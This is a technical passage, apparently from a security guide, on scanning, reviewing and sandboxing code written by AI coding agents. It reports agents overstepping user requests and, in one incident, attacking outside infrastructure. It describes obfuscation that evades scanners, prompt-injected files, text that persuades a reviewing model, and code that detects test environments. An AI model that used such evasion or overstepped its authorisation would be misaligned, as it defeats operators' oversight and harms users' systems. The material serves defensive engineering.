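A scan result applies only to the exact code the scanner read. If something changes before the run, the operator executes a different program from the one they approved. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap, and Rashidi describes the underlying mistake as checking something once and then trusting it forever.

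Sometimes the code runs before the check has finished. Rashidi cites a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.111 that allowed a project's code to run before the user had said whether to trust it. A later flaw, also fixed, let a malicious repository steal API keys at the same stage.

Edits create another gap because a file may change after an agent reads it and before its edit arrives. Althoubi tested 640 edits on 224 Python files. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that gave line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that had to match the surrounding code exactly never silently changed the wrong place. A harness should therefore require exact matches, and the scanner should read the whole file after the edit.

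Telling the agent to be careful isn't enough. Rashidi reports on TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in which rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and combined tools together reduced the rate of such gaps only from 12% to 8%. The harness and the operating system can enforce a stricter procedure:

1. Apply all pending edits, then scan every file that the command will execute. A command such as `make test` has almost nothing in it to scan, but the files it calls may contain a great deal.
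2. Pin the dependencies. Record the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages need, and set the installer to refuse anything that doesn't match.
3. Hash the scanned files and store the hashes with the result and the version of the scanner's rules.
4. Copy the files to a folder that the agent and its programs can't change. Compare the hashes there and run the code from that folder. If the files were still writable, a background program could alter them just after the comparison.
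5. Forbid later downloads by turning off network access or allowing only the addresses the task needs. Otherwise, the script could fetch and execute code that nobody has scanned.
6. Specify the interpreter by its full path and the image by its digest. Pydantic gives the same advice about paths for Monty, since the system might otherwise start a different program with the same name.
7. Rescan after any edit, even one made by a formatting tool, and after restoring a snapshot.

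The hashes for the backup script must also cover its settings file, because someone who changes the address in that file can use the script to steal data without altering its code. If the settings have to change often, the operator can leave them out of the hash and enforce the permitted address in the network controls instead.

Rescanning with pattern and syntax-tree checks can be quick because they only have to read the changed files. Data-flow tracking has to analyze the whole program again, because an edit in one file can create a data path through another.

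This procedure ensures that the code on disk is the code the scanner read. It doesn't cover code that a program assembles from ordinary-looking data while it runs, because that code doesn't exist when the scanner reads the files.

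## Why static scanning misses disguised code

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to read or to match against a rule. It works against static scanners because they examine only the text of the code and don't run it. Developers can close some of these gaps with better rules, but there is a mathematical limit on what any program can determine about another.

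### Why no scanner can be right about every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question such as "Does this program ever delete a file?" for every program. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. The theorem applies only to questions about what programs do, and only when the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. A scanner can easily answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete".

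To see why the theorem holds, suppose a perfect scanner could tell whether any program ever deletes the project folder. For any harmless calculation, a programmer could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes the folder. That program deletes the folder only if the calculation finishes, so the scanner's answer would also reveal whether the calculation finishes. Determining this for every calculation is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so the perfect scanner can't exist.

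Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, made a similar argument about viruses, defined as programs that modify other programs to include a copy of themselves. Suppose a detector can always correctly classify a program as a virus or not. Cohen imagines a program that runs this detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the result is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the result is "not a virus", it infects other programs, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases. A better detector might classify this program correctly, but someone could write a new program that runs the better detector instead.

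The problem remains when a detector watches what programs do, because legitimate and harmful programs can perform the same operations. Cohen points out that a compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) counts as a virus under this definition when it compiles a new version of itself. The detector therefore also has to work out which uses are legitimate.

### What a scanner can still do

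These results show that no scanner can correctly classify every program as safe or dangerous. A scanner can still avoid passing any dangerous program by rejecting whatever it can't analyse, but it will then reject some harmless code too. Cohen suggested a similar compromise, tolerating some false alarms, and even some missed viruses, in order to catch a large number.

PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it produced too many false positives, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025).

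The theorem also covers every possible program, including ones that nobody would write. Most of an agent's scripts are short and ordinary, and a scanner might judge nearly all of them correctly. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that researchers should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

One way to redefine the problem is to restrict the language. If an interpreter such as Monty has no operation for deleting files, nobody needs to predict whether a program will delete one, as long as the interpreter has no flaw. Another way is to ask a narrower question, such as whether the program deletes a file within one minute on a particular input. Running the program for a minute in a sandbox answers that question, which is the idea behind a trial run.

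### Code that appears only at run time

A program can store instructions as encoded text or in fragments, and reconstruct them only when it runs. A static scanner therefore finds meaningless text and a call that executes something, but not the instructions themselves.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm. GuardDog, an open-source scanner that uses Semgrep rules, caught more than 94% of the packages that sent out data or executed system commands. It caught only 7% of those that built and executed code at run time, because its rules weren't designed to detect this.

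Programs can also call a function whose name they work out only at runtime. *CHASE* (2026) reports that MalGuard, a detector that maps which functions call which others, couldn't trace these calls and so gave the malicious functions too little weight.

Even without encoding, there are usually many ways to write the same command, which helps explain why most denylists in the ShellSieve test were fragile.

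### Code that arrives later

A scanner can't examine code that is still on someone else's server. A short installer may contain nothing suspicious except a download, and the owner of the server can change the downloaded file after the scan.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PyGuard, a detector for malicious Python packages. It was the most accurate tool in the paper's main test but missed 19 malicious packages. Six of these installed code from a remote repository at run time, eight imported a separate malicious package, and five kept the payload in files that weren't written in Python. PyGuard examines only a package's own Python code, so better pattern matching wouldn't have helped with any of the 19. The procedure in the previous section covers most of these cases, because it pins dependencies, forbids later downloads and scans every file that will run.

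### Behaviour that depends on unknown values

A program may check the date, the machine's name or a setting before it does anything harmful. A static scanner can read the condition, but the result depends on when and where the program runs. The scanner could examine both outcomes, but each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of paths through the program, so 30 conditions produce 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. *PyFEX* (2026) presents a tool that explores these paths in Python programs to find threats that evade detection.

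In the npm study by Guo and colleagues, code that checked its surroundings and code that resisted analysis were among the hardest to detect. Detection rates for code that resisted analysis ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the tool. Only 42 packages contained such code, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the gap between tools.

### Harm spread over several steps

Reading a computer's name and sending a web request are each harmless, but a program that does both may be reporting a crash or stealing information. On average, the tools in the npm study detected 40.0% of packages that only collected data, 72.2% of those that only transmitted data, and 85.4% of those that did both.

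Harnesses usually check an agent's commands one at a time, so they can miss harmful behavior spread across several commands. An agent might read a credentials file in its tenth command and upload an archive in its hundredth, and neither would look unusual alone. A scanner can connect them only if it keeps a record of what earlier commands read and wrote. An operator can get some of the same benefit more simply by tightening the rules for outgoing traffic after a task accesses a sensitive file.

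### Three worms in 2007

An early experiment by Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested how much obfuscation weakens real scanners. They replaced fixed values in three compiled computer worms with calculations. Each calculation always gave the same result, but a scanner couldn't easily find that result without running the program. This hid where the program would jump next and which data it used.

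All four commercial virus scanners in the test recognised the three original worms. After the rewriting, Kaspersky and Ikarus recognised none, and McAfee and AntiVir recognised two each. Those four detections relied at least partly on stored data that the rewriting had not changed.

The researchers also tried a more advanced detector, which looked for programs that copy themselves to another location rather than for known byte sequences. It recognised all three original worms but none of the rewritten ones.

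The rewriting rarely broke programs. The researchers applied it to 93 standard Linux utilities, which then passed all 210 checks in their own test script. The rewriting more than tripled the size of a program's code on average, but an attacker has little reason to care about that.

Moser and colleagues also designed a calculation that is as hard to analyze exactly as 3-satisfiability, a standard example of a hard logic problem. That guarantee covers only the worst case, and other researchers later found that heuristics aimed at this kind of construction could defeat it with high probability.

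The experiment is small and old, and it used compiled programs. Agents mostly write source code, which gives a scanner more information, such as function names and imports. The paper's main recommendation, to add dynamic analysis because most disguises stop working once the code runs, has held up better.

### Detectors with and without obfuscation

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports a more recent and much larger test. Guo and colleagues first ran 11 detectors on 4,757 Python packages, about half of them malicious. They then put 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages from this set through a ready-made obfuscation program, which renamed variables, disguised the structure of branches and loops, and encoded text. Obfuscating the harmless packages too reveals whether a detector recognises malicious behaviour or merely reacts to the disguise.

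The table shows six of these detectors, as well as GPT-4.1 working without any added knowledge.

| Detector | Method | Recall, plain | Recall, obfuscated | Precision, plain | Precision, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Semgrep rules | 94.4% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| PyPI's malware checks | Broad text rules | 99.2% | 97.0% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Hercule | CodeQL analysis | 84.5% | 83.4% | 90.7% | 85.6% |
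| SAP-RF | Machine learning on statistics of the code | 78.1% | 46.9% | 92.2% | 76.0% |
| Cerebro | Machine learning on sequences of behaviour | 85.9% | 76.7% | 90.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | General language model | 98.4% | 98.8% | 94.7% | 61.7% |
| PyGuard | GPT-4.1 with a library of known patterns | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 97.6% |

SAP-RF's performance fell the most because it relies on surface statistics of the code, which the obfuscation program changed. Hercule's recall hardly fell, probably because renaming a variable doesn't change where its data goes. GPT-4.1 kept its high recall but flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages, or about 63%, because it was largely detecting the obfuscation.

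High recall on disguised malware can therefore be misleading. In an extreme case from the npm study, the static mode of a tool called Packj flagged 86.0% of the malicious packages with obfuscated text. It also flagged 85.5% of the harmless packages (6,234 of 7,288), so its alerts were almost no help in telling the two apart.

Obfuscation lowered GuardDog's recall by 13 percentage points. Its recall was only 68.1% on a separate set of more recent packages without added obfuscation. Keeping GuardDog's rules up to date may therefore matter more than preparing them for this kind of obfuscation.

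PyGuard's results warrant some caution because its developers also built the benchmark. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports similar figures for several of the same tools. However, it used almost the same obfuscated packages and the same obfuscation program, so it adds little independent support.

### Attackers who test against the scanner

Unlike a ready-made obfuscation program, a real attacker can adapt to the scanner by changing a payload until it passes. Montaruli and colleagues simulated this with software that repeatedly altered malicious Python packages to make a detector less likely to flag them. The alterations got past several leading detectors with a success rate of 87.42%.

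The researchers also trained their own machine-learning detector on altered packages. This made it 2.5 times as robust in the laboratory, but the benefit was small in practice. They ran the original and retrained versions on 122,398 packages from PyPI over 80 days. The retrained version found six more obfuscated malicious packages but two fewer unobfuscated ones.

The npm study found that 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique, and attributed this to npm not scanning packages before publication. Blocking code based on a scan gives attackers more reason to disguise it, so the undisguised share is probably lower on systems that do this.

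Attackers can also put code where scanners don't look. About 21% of the malicious npm packages relied entirely on installation commands in their settings files and had no malicious JavaScript. Guo and colleagues suggest that organisations consider turning off installation scripts for untrusted packages. Some legitimate tools need these scripts, so operators who turn them off will have to approve exceptions.

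### Refusing code that nobody can read

The main counterargument is that an agent seldom has a good reason to write unreadable code, so a scanner can reject a script simply because it can't analyze it. Moser and colleagues considered the same idea in 2007 but objected that legitimate companies also obfuscate software, for example to protect their intellectual property.

That objection is weaker for agents because the operator owns the code and usually wants it to be readable. A false alarm is also easier to resolve, because the agent can rewrite the script in plain form and try again, while a package registry would have to persuade an outside developer to do so. Retries need the same limit as those after other alerts.

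Heavy disguise is also fairly easy to notice. In the npm study, packages with four or more evasion techniques were detected by more tools on average than any other group, because the disguise itself left traces. Packages with two or three techniques were harder to catch than those with one. A rule for refusing code therefore can't rely only on the code looking extremely strange.

Judging code by its appearance also produces many false alarms, as GPT-4.1's results show. Smaller or different models may miss malicious code instead. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, GPT-4o flagged 62.1% of the harmless obfuscated packages, while GPT-4o-mini missed 84.9% of the malicious ones. In *Digital Camouflage* (2025), which tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in obfuscated functions, GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 75%. Newer models may do better, but these results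 are a reason not to let a model decide what counts as "unreadable" from a general impression.

Refusing specific operations is safer. A rule might reject any script that the scanner can't parse, or that executes text decoded or put together at run time. Some harmless code also executes text this way. In the tests of Python packages, 58% of GuardDog's errors came from alerts about legitimate code execution, such as a package that finds its own version number by executing a small file. An agent can easily avoid this by reading the number as text.

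These tests used published packages, most of them written by people, so they don't measure how often such a rule would interrupt an agent. An operator can find out by running the rule on old logs before letting it block anything.

The rule against disguised code doesn't catch harmful code that is readable. The cleanup script that deleted a developer's live files, for example, wasn't disguised. The rule mainly forces an attacker to write code that can be checked against the other rules.

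### Encoded data, minified files and generated code

Three kinds of legitimate content are hard to read, and a refusal rule has to allow for them.

Encoding is the most common disguise, but developers also often use it for harmless data. Base64, for example, lets them store images, certificates and other files as letters and digits in web pages and test files. In the npm study, harmless packages had more Base64 passages than malicious ones, so counting encoded passages is a poor way to find malware.

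How the program uses the data is more informative. Guo and colleagues compare two packages that use similar functions. The harmless one fetches an image from a local server and encodes it. The malicious one encodes a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sends it to an outside address. Three leading scanners wrongly flagged the harmless package. A better rule would allow encoded data but block its execution once decoded. It should also depend on where the data came from and where it goes.

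The scanner can decode common formats itself and scan the result. It also needs to scan files that aren't supposed to contain code. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* describes an npm package that extracted text from a logo image during installation and executed it. No image library needs to execute an image's contents, so a rule against executing decoded data would apply here too.

Minified files are JavaScript or CSS files that a build tool has shrunk by removing spaces and shortening names, so that browsers can download them faster. They can look much like obfuscated code. An agent has little reason to write one directly, because it can write readable source and have the build tool minify it. The operator can therefore scan the source, build the minified file in a clean environment and use that copy. For a minified file from a third party, the scanner can compare its hash with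 that of an approved release, although a match doesn't show that the release is safe. Exempting files because their names suggest minified code would be a mistake, since an attacker can choose the name.

Generated code is source code that a program produces from a short definition, such as a description of a database. It is often too long for anyone to review, although a scanner can usually parse it. The operator can review the definition instead, then run a pinned version of the generator and check whether its output matches the agent's copy. Some generators add the date or order items differently on each run, which makes an exact comparison fail. In that case, it is simpler to discard the agent's copy and keep the new one.

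The generator also needs checking because it runs with whatever access the build has. The npm study mentions that Prisma, a legitimate tool that generates database code, starts through the same kind of installation script that most malicious packages use. An operator who has turned these scripts off can approve Prisma's script by package name, version and hash, and run it without network access if it doesn't need to download anything.

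## Adding a model's review and a trial run

A rule can't check whether a command fits what the user asked for, and a static scanner can't inspect code that a program assembles while it runs. To cover these gaps, an operator can have a second language model review risky actions, or first run the code in an isolated environment and record what it does. Both methods take longer than applying a rule, and both produce errors. In this section, a run is one execution of a script, or one session in which an agent tries out a skill.

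### What the reviewer receives and returns

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, selects those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. A denylist can only permit or forbid that kind of command. A reviewing model also receives the user's request, so it can block the command because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's incident log.

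Auto mode is Claude Code's version of this review. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Codex has a similar optional feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents.

| | Auto-review in Codex | Auto mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as blocked network access or edits outside permitted folders | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project, unless a narrow rule already allows them |
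| What the reviewer receives | User messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results, and the proposed action | User messages and the agent's tool calls |
| What a refusal does | Gives the agent the reasons and tells it to find a safer way or ask the user | Gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way |
| Limit on refusals | Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

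If Claude Code is running with no user present, it stops altogether when it reaches the limit. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

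This saves a lot of time, but what the reviewer can catch then depends on the sandbox's settings. By default, Codex can change most files in the project folder without asking. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* points out that an agent could alter an installed package in that folder, such as the code formatter Prettier. If the user's editor runs that copy whenever the user saves a file, the altered code will run outside the sandbox without review.

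Broad permission rules create a similar gap. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Claude Code ignores rules this broad while auto mode is on.

### How often reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's original design has two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. The model reasons about an action at length and decides again only if the filter blocks it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

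As with CodeShield's two tiers, the slower stage never examines what the quick stage has passed.

The table collects the main published results. For OpenAI's tests, the miss rates are calculated from the published detection rates.

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Actions that OpenAI staff had approved | 0.9% refused |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections that steal data or run remote code | 0.7% missed |
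| Codex | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% of action sequences missed |
| Claude Code | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% refused |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% missed |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the two products, because each company chose its own tests. The measured rate of 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The MonitoringBench figure counts a sequence as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than catching every dangerous action. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to its prompt injection test, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most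 of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. More training examples of dangerous commands might do little to prevent such errors, since the difficulty is in interpreting the request.

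A stress test built around such ambiguity produced much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios in which the agent could easily act on the wrong branch, job, service or file. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode doesn't send to the reviewer, but it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did send. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so 81% isn't an estimate for normal work, but the experiment shows that an operator shouldn't rely on a reviewer to work out what a vague request permits. Naming the exact branch or job in the request is a simple precaution.

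Without a reviewing model, the reviewer is often a tired person. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers may do better. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, and they probably don't read them all closely.

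Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That seems right, provided there are few enough such changes for someone to read each one properly.

### Auto-review and the Hugging Face incident

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the agents' activity. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this test and confirms that auto-review was off in the evaluation environment.

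The result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many records it tested, what share of the dangerous actions the reviewer flagged, or how many harmless actions it would have blocked. In a group of about 700 agents, a single missed action could matter a lot, because the agent that took it could share credentials with all the others. On the other hand, a live reviewer would have interrupted agents after repeated refusals, which a replay can't show.

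Auto-review in its normal form might also have missed the message board. It checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and the agents wrote their notes with access that OpenAI had already given them. The replay described earlier tested a different system, which also monitors the models' reasoning.

The standing instructions and harness from OpenAI's products are a simpler safeguard that may have mattered as much. When OpenAI later tested models with them, it found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. This result was also preliminary.

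### Text that tries to persuade the reviewer

An attacker can try to mislead a reviewing model through the text it reads. For example, a comment in a script might state that the security team has approved an upload. The agent can also mislead the model without any attacker, by explaining convincingly why a dangerous step is fine.

Anthropic withholds from the reviewer everything the agent writes to explain itself, as well as the results of tool calls, where hostile text from web pages and files would appear. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer sees only the user's request and a command that sends secrets to an unknown address, which are enough to justify a refusal.

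Removing this material also improved accuracy. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool results back, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

A reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The reviewer may also have only the name of a script that was already in the repository, because the script's contents normally reach the agent as a tool result, so a separate scanner should read the file.

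Codex's reviewer does receive tool results and can look up missing information, which helps with questions like these but exposes it to hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

Neither approach removes text inside the code. An operator who builds a reviewer can give it a copy with the comments stripped, as long as the harness runs the original. Text strings have to stay because they may contain commands or addresses. It also makes sense to refuse code that contains any passage addressed to a reviewer, since ordinary code has no need for one.

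Systems with several agents need an additional check. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the second agent's task looks authorised even if the user never asked for it. Claude Code reviews the instruction when the first agent sends it, and the second agent's actions before returning the results.

It is hard to judge from the available comparison how well these measures work against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode's effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without auto-review was 19.03%. The sandbox was also off in that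 run, so it may account for part of the difference. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

### How a trial run works

A model that only reads code still has to predict what the code will do. In a trial run, the operator executes the code in a disposable environment and observes what it does.

The backup script from the section on rules is a good candidate for a trial run. None of the five static checks covered the address in its settings file. A trial run with that file would record an attempt to connect to the address, and the operator could compare it with the address of the company's own server.

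A basic trial run has five steps:

1. Create a fresh sandbox with no real credentials and no storage that other runs can read.
2. Add harmless input files and dummy credentials. Give each dummy a different value, so that its source is clear if it turns up elsewhere.
3. List the files and their hashes, then run the code from an ordinary user account with a time limit.
4. Record every process that starts, every file it opens and every connection it attempts. Keep the records where the code can't change them.
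5. Compare the files with the earlier list, save the records and destroy the sandbox.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested skills this way. Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 300 seconds in a Docker container trying out each skill's functions with dummy inputs, while strace recorded the program's requests to the operating system and tcpdump recorded network traffic. The researchers told the model to skip anything dangerous and note what it had skipped. Their records therefore include both observed behaviour and harmful instructions that the model noted but did not carry out.

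A scoring formula combines the two. Each suspicious pattern gets 40, 70 or 100 points for its severity, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the evidence. The factor is 1.00 for an executed action and usually 0.70 for an instruction traceable to the skill's own files. The total, capped at 100, is the highest score plus a tenth of the sum of the others, plus a bonus of up to 15 for independent evidence. For example, two unexecuted instructions, one of high severity and one of medium, would score 100 × 0.70 = 70 and 70 × 0.70 = 49, for a total of 70 + 4.9 = 74.9 before any bonus. The threshold for calling a skill malicious is 35.

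*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of dummy secrets. Its system, SkillDetonate, intercepts each attempt to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, and returns a unique marker instead. It then treats as tainted any file written by a process that has read the marker, and anything derived from that file. This works even if the program compresses or encrypts the data, because the system follows connections between files and processes and doesn't have to recognise the contents. The agent also receives only the marker, so if the marker appears in a later command, the system can trace it to the file it came from.

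SkillDetonate raises an alert if tainted data goes to an address that isn't on an allowlist, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instructions during the run, these are also passed to the agent so the system can observe their effects.

### What evidence from runs adds

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 700 skills and set aside 140 for the final test, 80 malicious and 60 benign. They used the rest to develop their own detector and to choose how many alerts each existing scanner had to raise before a skill counted as malicious.

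They summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either precision or recall is low. The first four rows of the table show existing scanners. The last four show versions of the researchers' detector, which uses language models to reach a verdict from the evidence listed.

| Method | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
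|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static alerts | 28 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Contents and trial run | 63 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
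| Contents, static alerts and trial run | 68 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

More than half the test skills were malicious, which inflates the F1 scores. A detector that flagged every skill would score 0.73, slightly better than YARA, Cisco's scanner with a language model, or the researchers' models reading only the contents. Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use, where malicious skills are rarer.

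Alert counts were nearly useless for telling malicious skills from benign ones. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one. Cisco's scanner did better, but it still flagged 33 of the 60 benign skills. Adding a small language model, Qwen3 8B, to that scanner made it worse on both counts, so a model's review does not always improve a scanner.

Evidence from trial runs made the largest difference, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.85. Adding static alerts raised it to 0.89, because the system caught five more malicious skills with no new false alarms. On their own, static alerts made the models so cautious about flagging skills that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones.

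It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from running the skills. The trial runs also brought in Claude Opus 4.8, which read each skill and noted the instructions it refused to follow. The Qwen models that reached the verdict didn't have these notes when they judged a skill from its contents alone. A fairer comparison would give them Claude's notes on the skill without a trial run.

The sample is also small. Five false alarms among 60 benign skills is a rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. One of the five was a research tool that used an API key and had a normal installation command from its supplier. The trial run gave it 27.5 points, below the threshold, and one finding in the report labeled the command benign. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92. A person reading the report could have spotted the contradiction quickly.

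Ji and colleagues provide better evidence that observed behaviour matters. Their system, SkillDetonate, caught 97% of attacks in a benchmark and raised false alarms in 2% of tests on benign skills. When they turned off the tracking of marked secrets, it caught almost as many attacks, but the false-alarm rate rose to 16%. Many benign skills read a sensitive file or use the network, and the tracking shows whether they send the secret out. The 2% figure comes from only 50 benign skills, each tested in three forms.

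Detection averaged 87% on 622 malicious skills found in public use. Disguising malicious skills defeated most scanners that examined only files but had little effect on SkillDetonate.

### Skills and freshly written code

These results come from packaged skills, which differ from code an agent has just written in ways that affect both defences. A third party publishes a skill in a fixed form for many people to use, so an operator can test it once, record its hash and spread the effort over every later use. An agent writes a script for a particular request, and the script may run only once.

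SkillDetonate averaged 153 seconds per skill. In Truong-Le and colleagues' full system, the models typically took another 109 seconds to reach a verdict after the trial run. Such delays are acceptable before installing a skill but not before each of 200 commands. For an agent's own code, trial runs are more practical when limited to a few cases, such as a new dependency, an installation script or a program that will later run with real credentials.

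A reviewer can check a skill against its published description, but has to check an agent's script against the user's request, which may be a single vague sentence. Scripts are easier to test, however, because the operator can run them directly, while a skill written partly in ordinary language does nothing until an agent follows it.

### What a clean trial run leaves open

A trial run covers only one path through the program. In Ji and colleagues' tests on real skills, most misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harmful behaviour to record. Other skills did nothing because they needed a working server, an account or an API key that the sandbox lacked. A few ran out of time.

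Repeating the run has limited value. If a harmful branch runs in one trial out of ten, five independent trials will still miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it depends on a date or on the name of a particular company's machine, identical trials will never reveal it. Varying the inputs, the date and the contents of the sandbox is therefore more useful than running the same test again. Stand-ins for outside services can also keep a program from stopping early, though making them convincing takes a lot of work.

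Some code behaves differently when it is being observed. Ordinary malware has long checked for signs of a test environment, and a skill can go further by asking the agent whether it seems to be in one. Neither study measured how well its detector works against attackers who adapt to the trial run. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

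A trial run that reveals harm therefore deserves more weight than one that doesn't. If a program sends a dummy key to an unknown address, the operator has a strong reason to block it. If the program does no visible harm, that result applies only to the conditions of the trial, so the operator should still run it in a sandbox with restricted network access and only the credentials it needs.

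## Combining scanning and resetting, with worked numbers

A scanner misses some dangerous code, and a reset can't undo what the code has already done. Using both in a fixed order partly covers each weakness, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much. In this section, a run is one agent task from start to finish.

### The procedure in order

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives an algorithm called Commit Boundary for executing code that an agent has written. With one change of order, its steps are:

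1. **Parse.** The harness turns the code into a syntax tree, and refuses the code if this fails.
2. **Scan.** Between 50 and 100 rules look for system calls, network access and file operations, and produce a risk score.
3. **Approve or refuse.** Code with a low score goes ahead. If the score is above a threshold, the harness asks a person, or blocks the code if nobody is available.
4. **Run in a fresh environment.** A new container executes the code, with limits on time, memory and network access.
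5. **Check the output.** The harness rejects the result if the code crashed, ran out of time or produced output that fails validation.
6. **Export.** The agent receives the result.
7. **Destroy.** The harness deletes the container.

Maloyan's version releases the container before checking the output. That works for a calculation that returns only text. But a coding task also leaves changed files, which the operator has to inspect before exporting, and if they find something wrong, they will want the container as evidence.

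The published algorithm also writes to the log only at the end of a successful run, so refused code and failed runs leave no record. Operators most need to count these cases, so the harness should log the outcome of every step.

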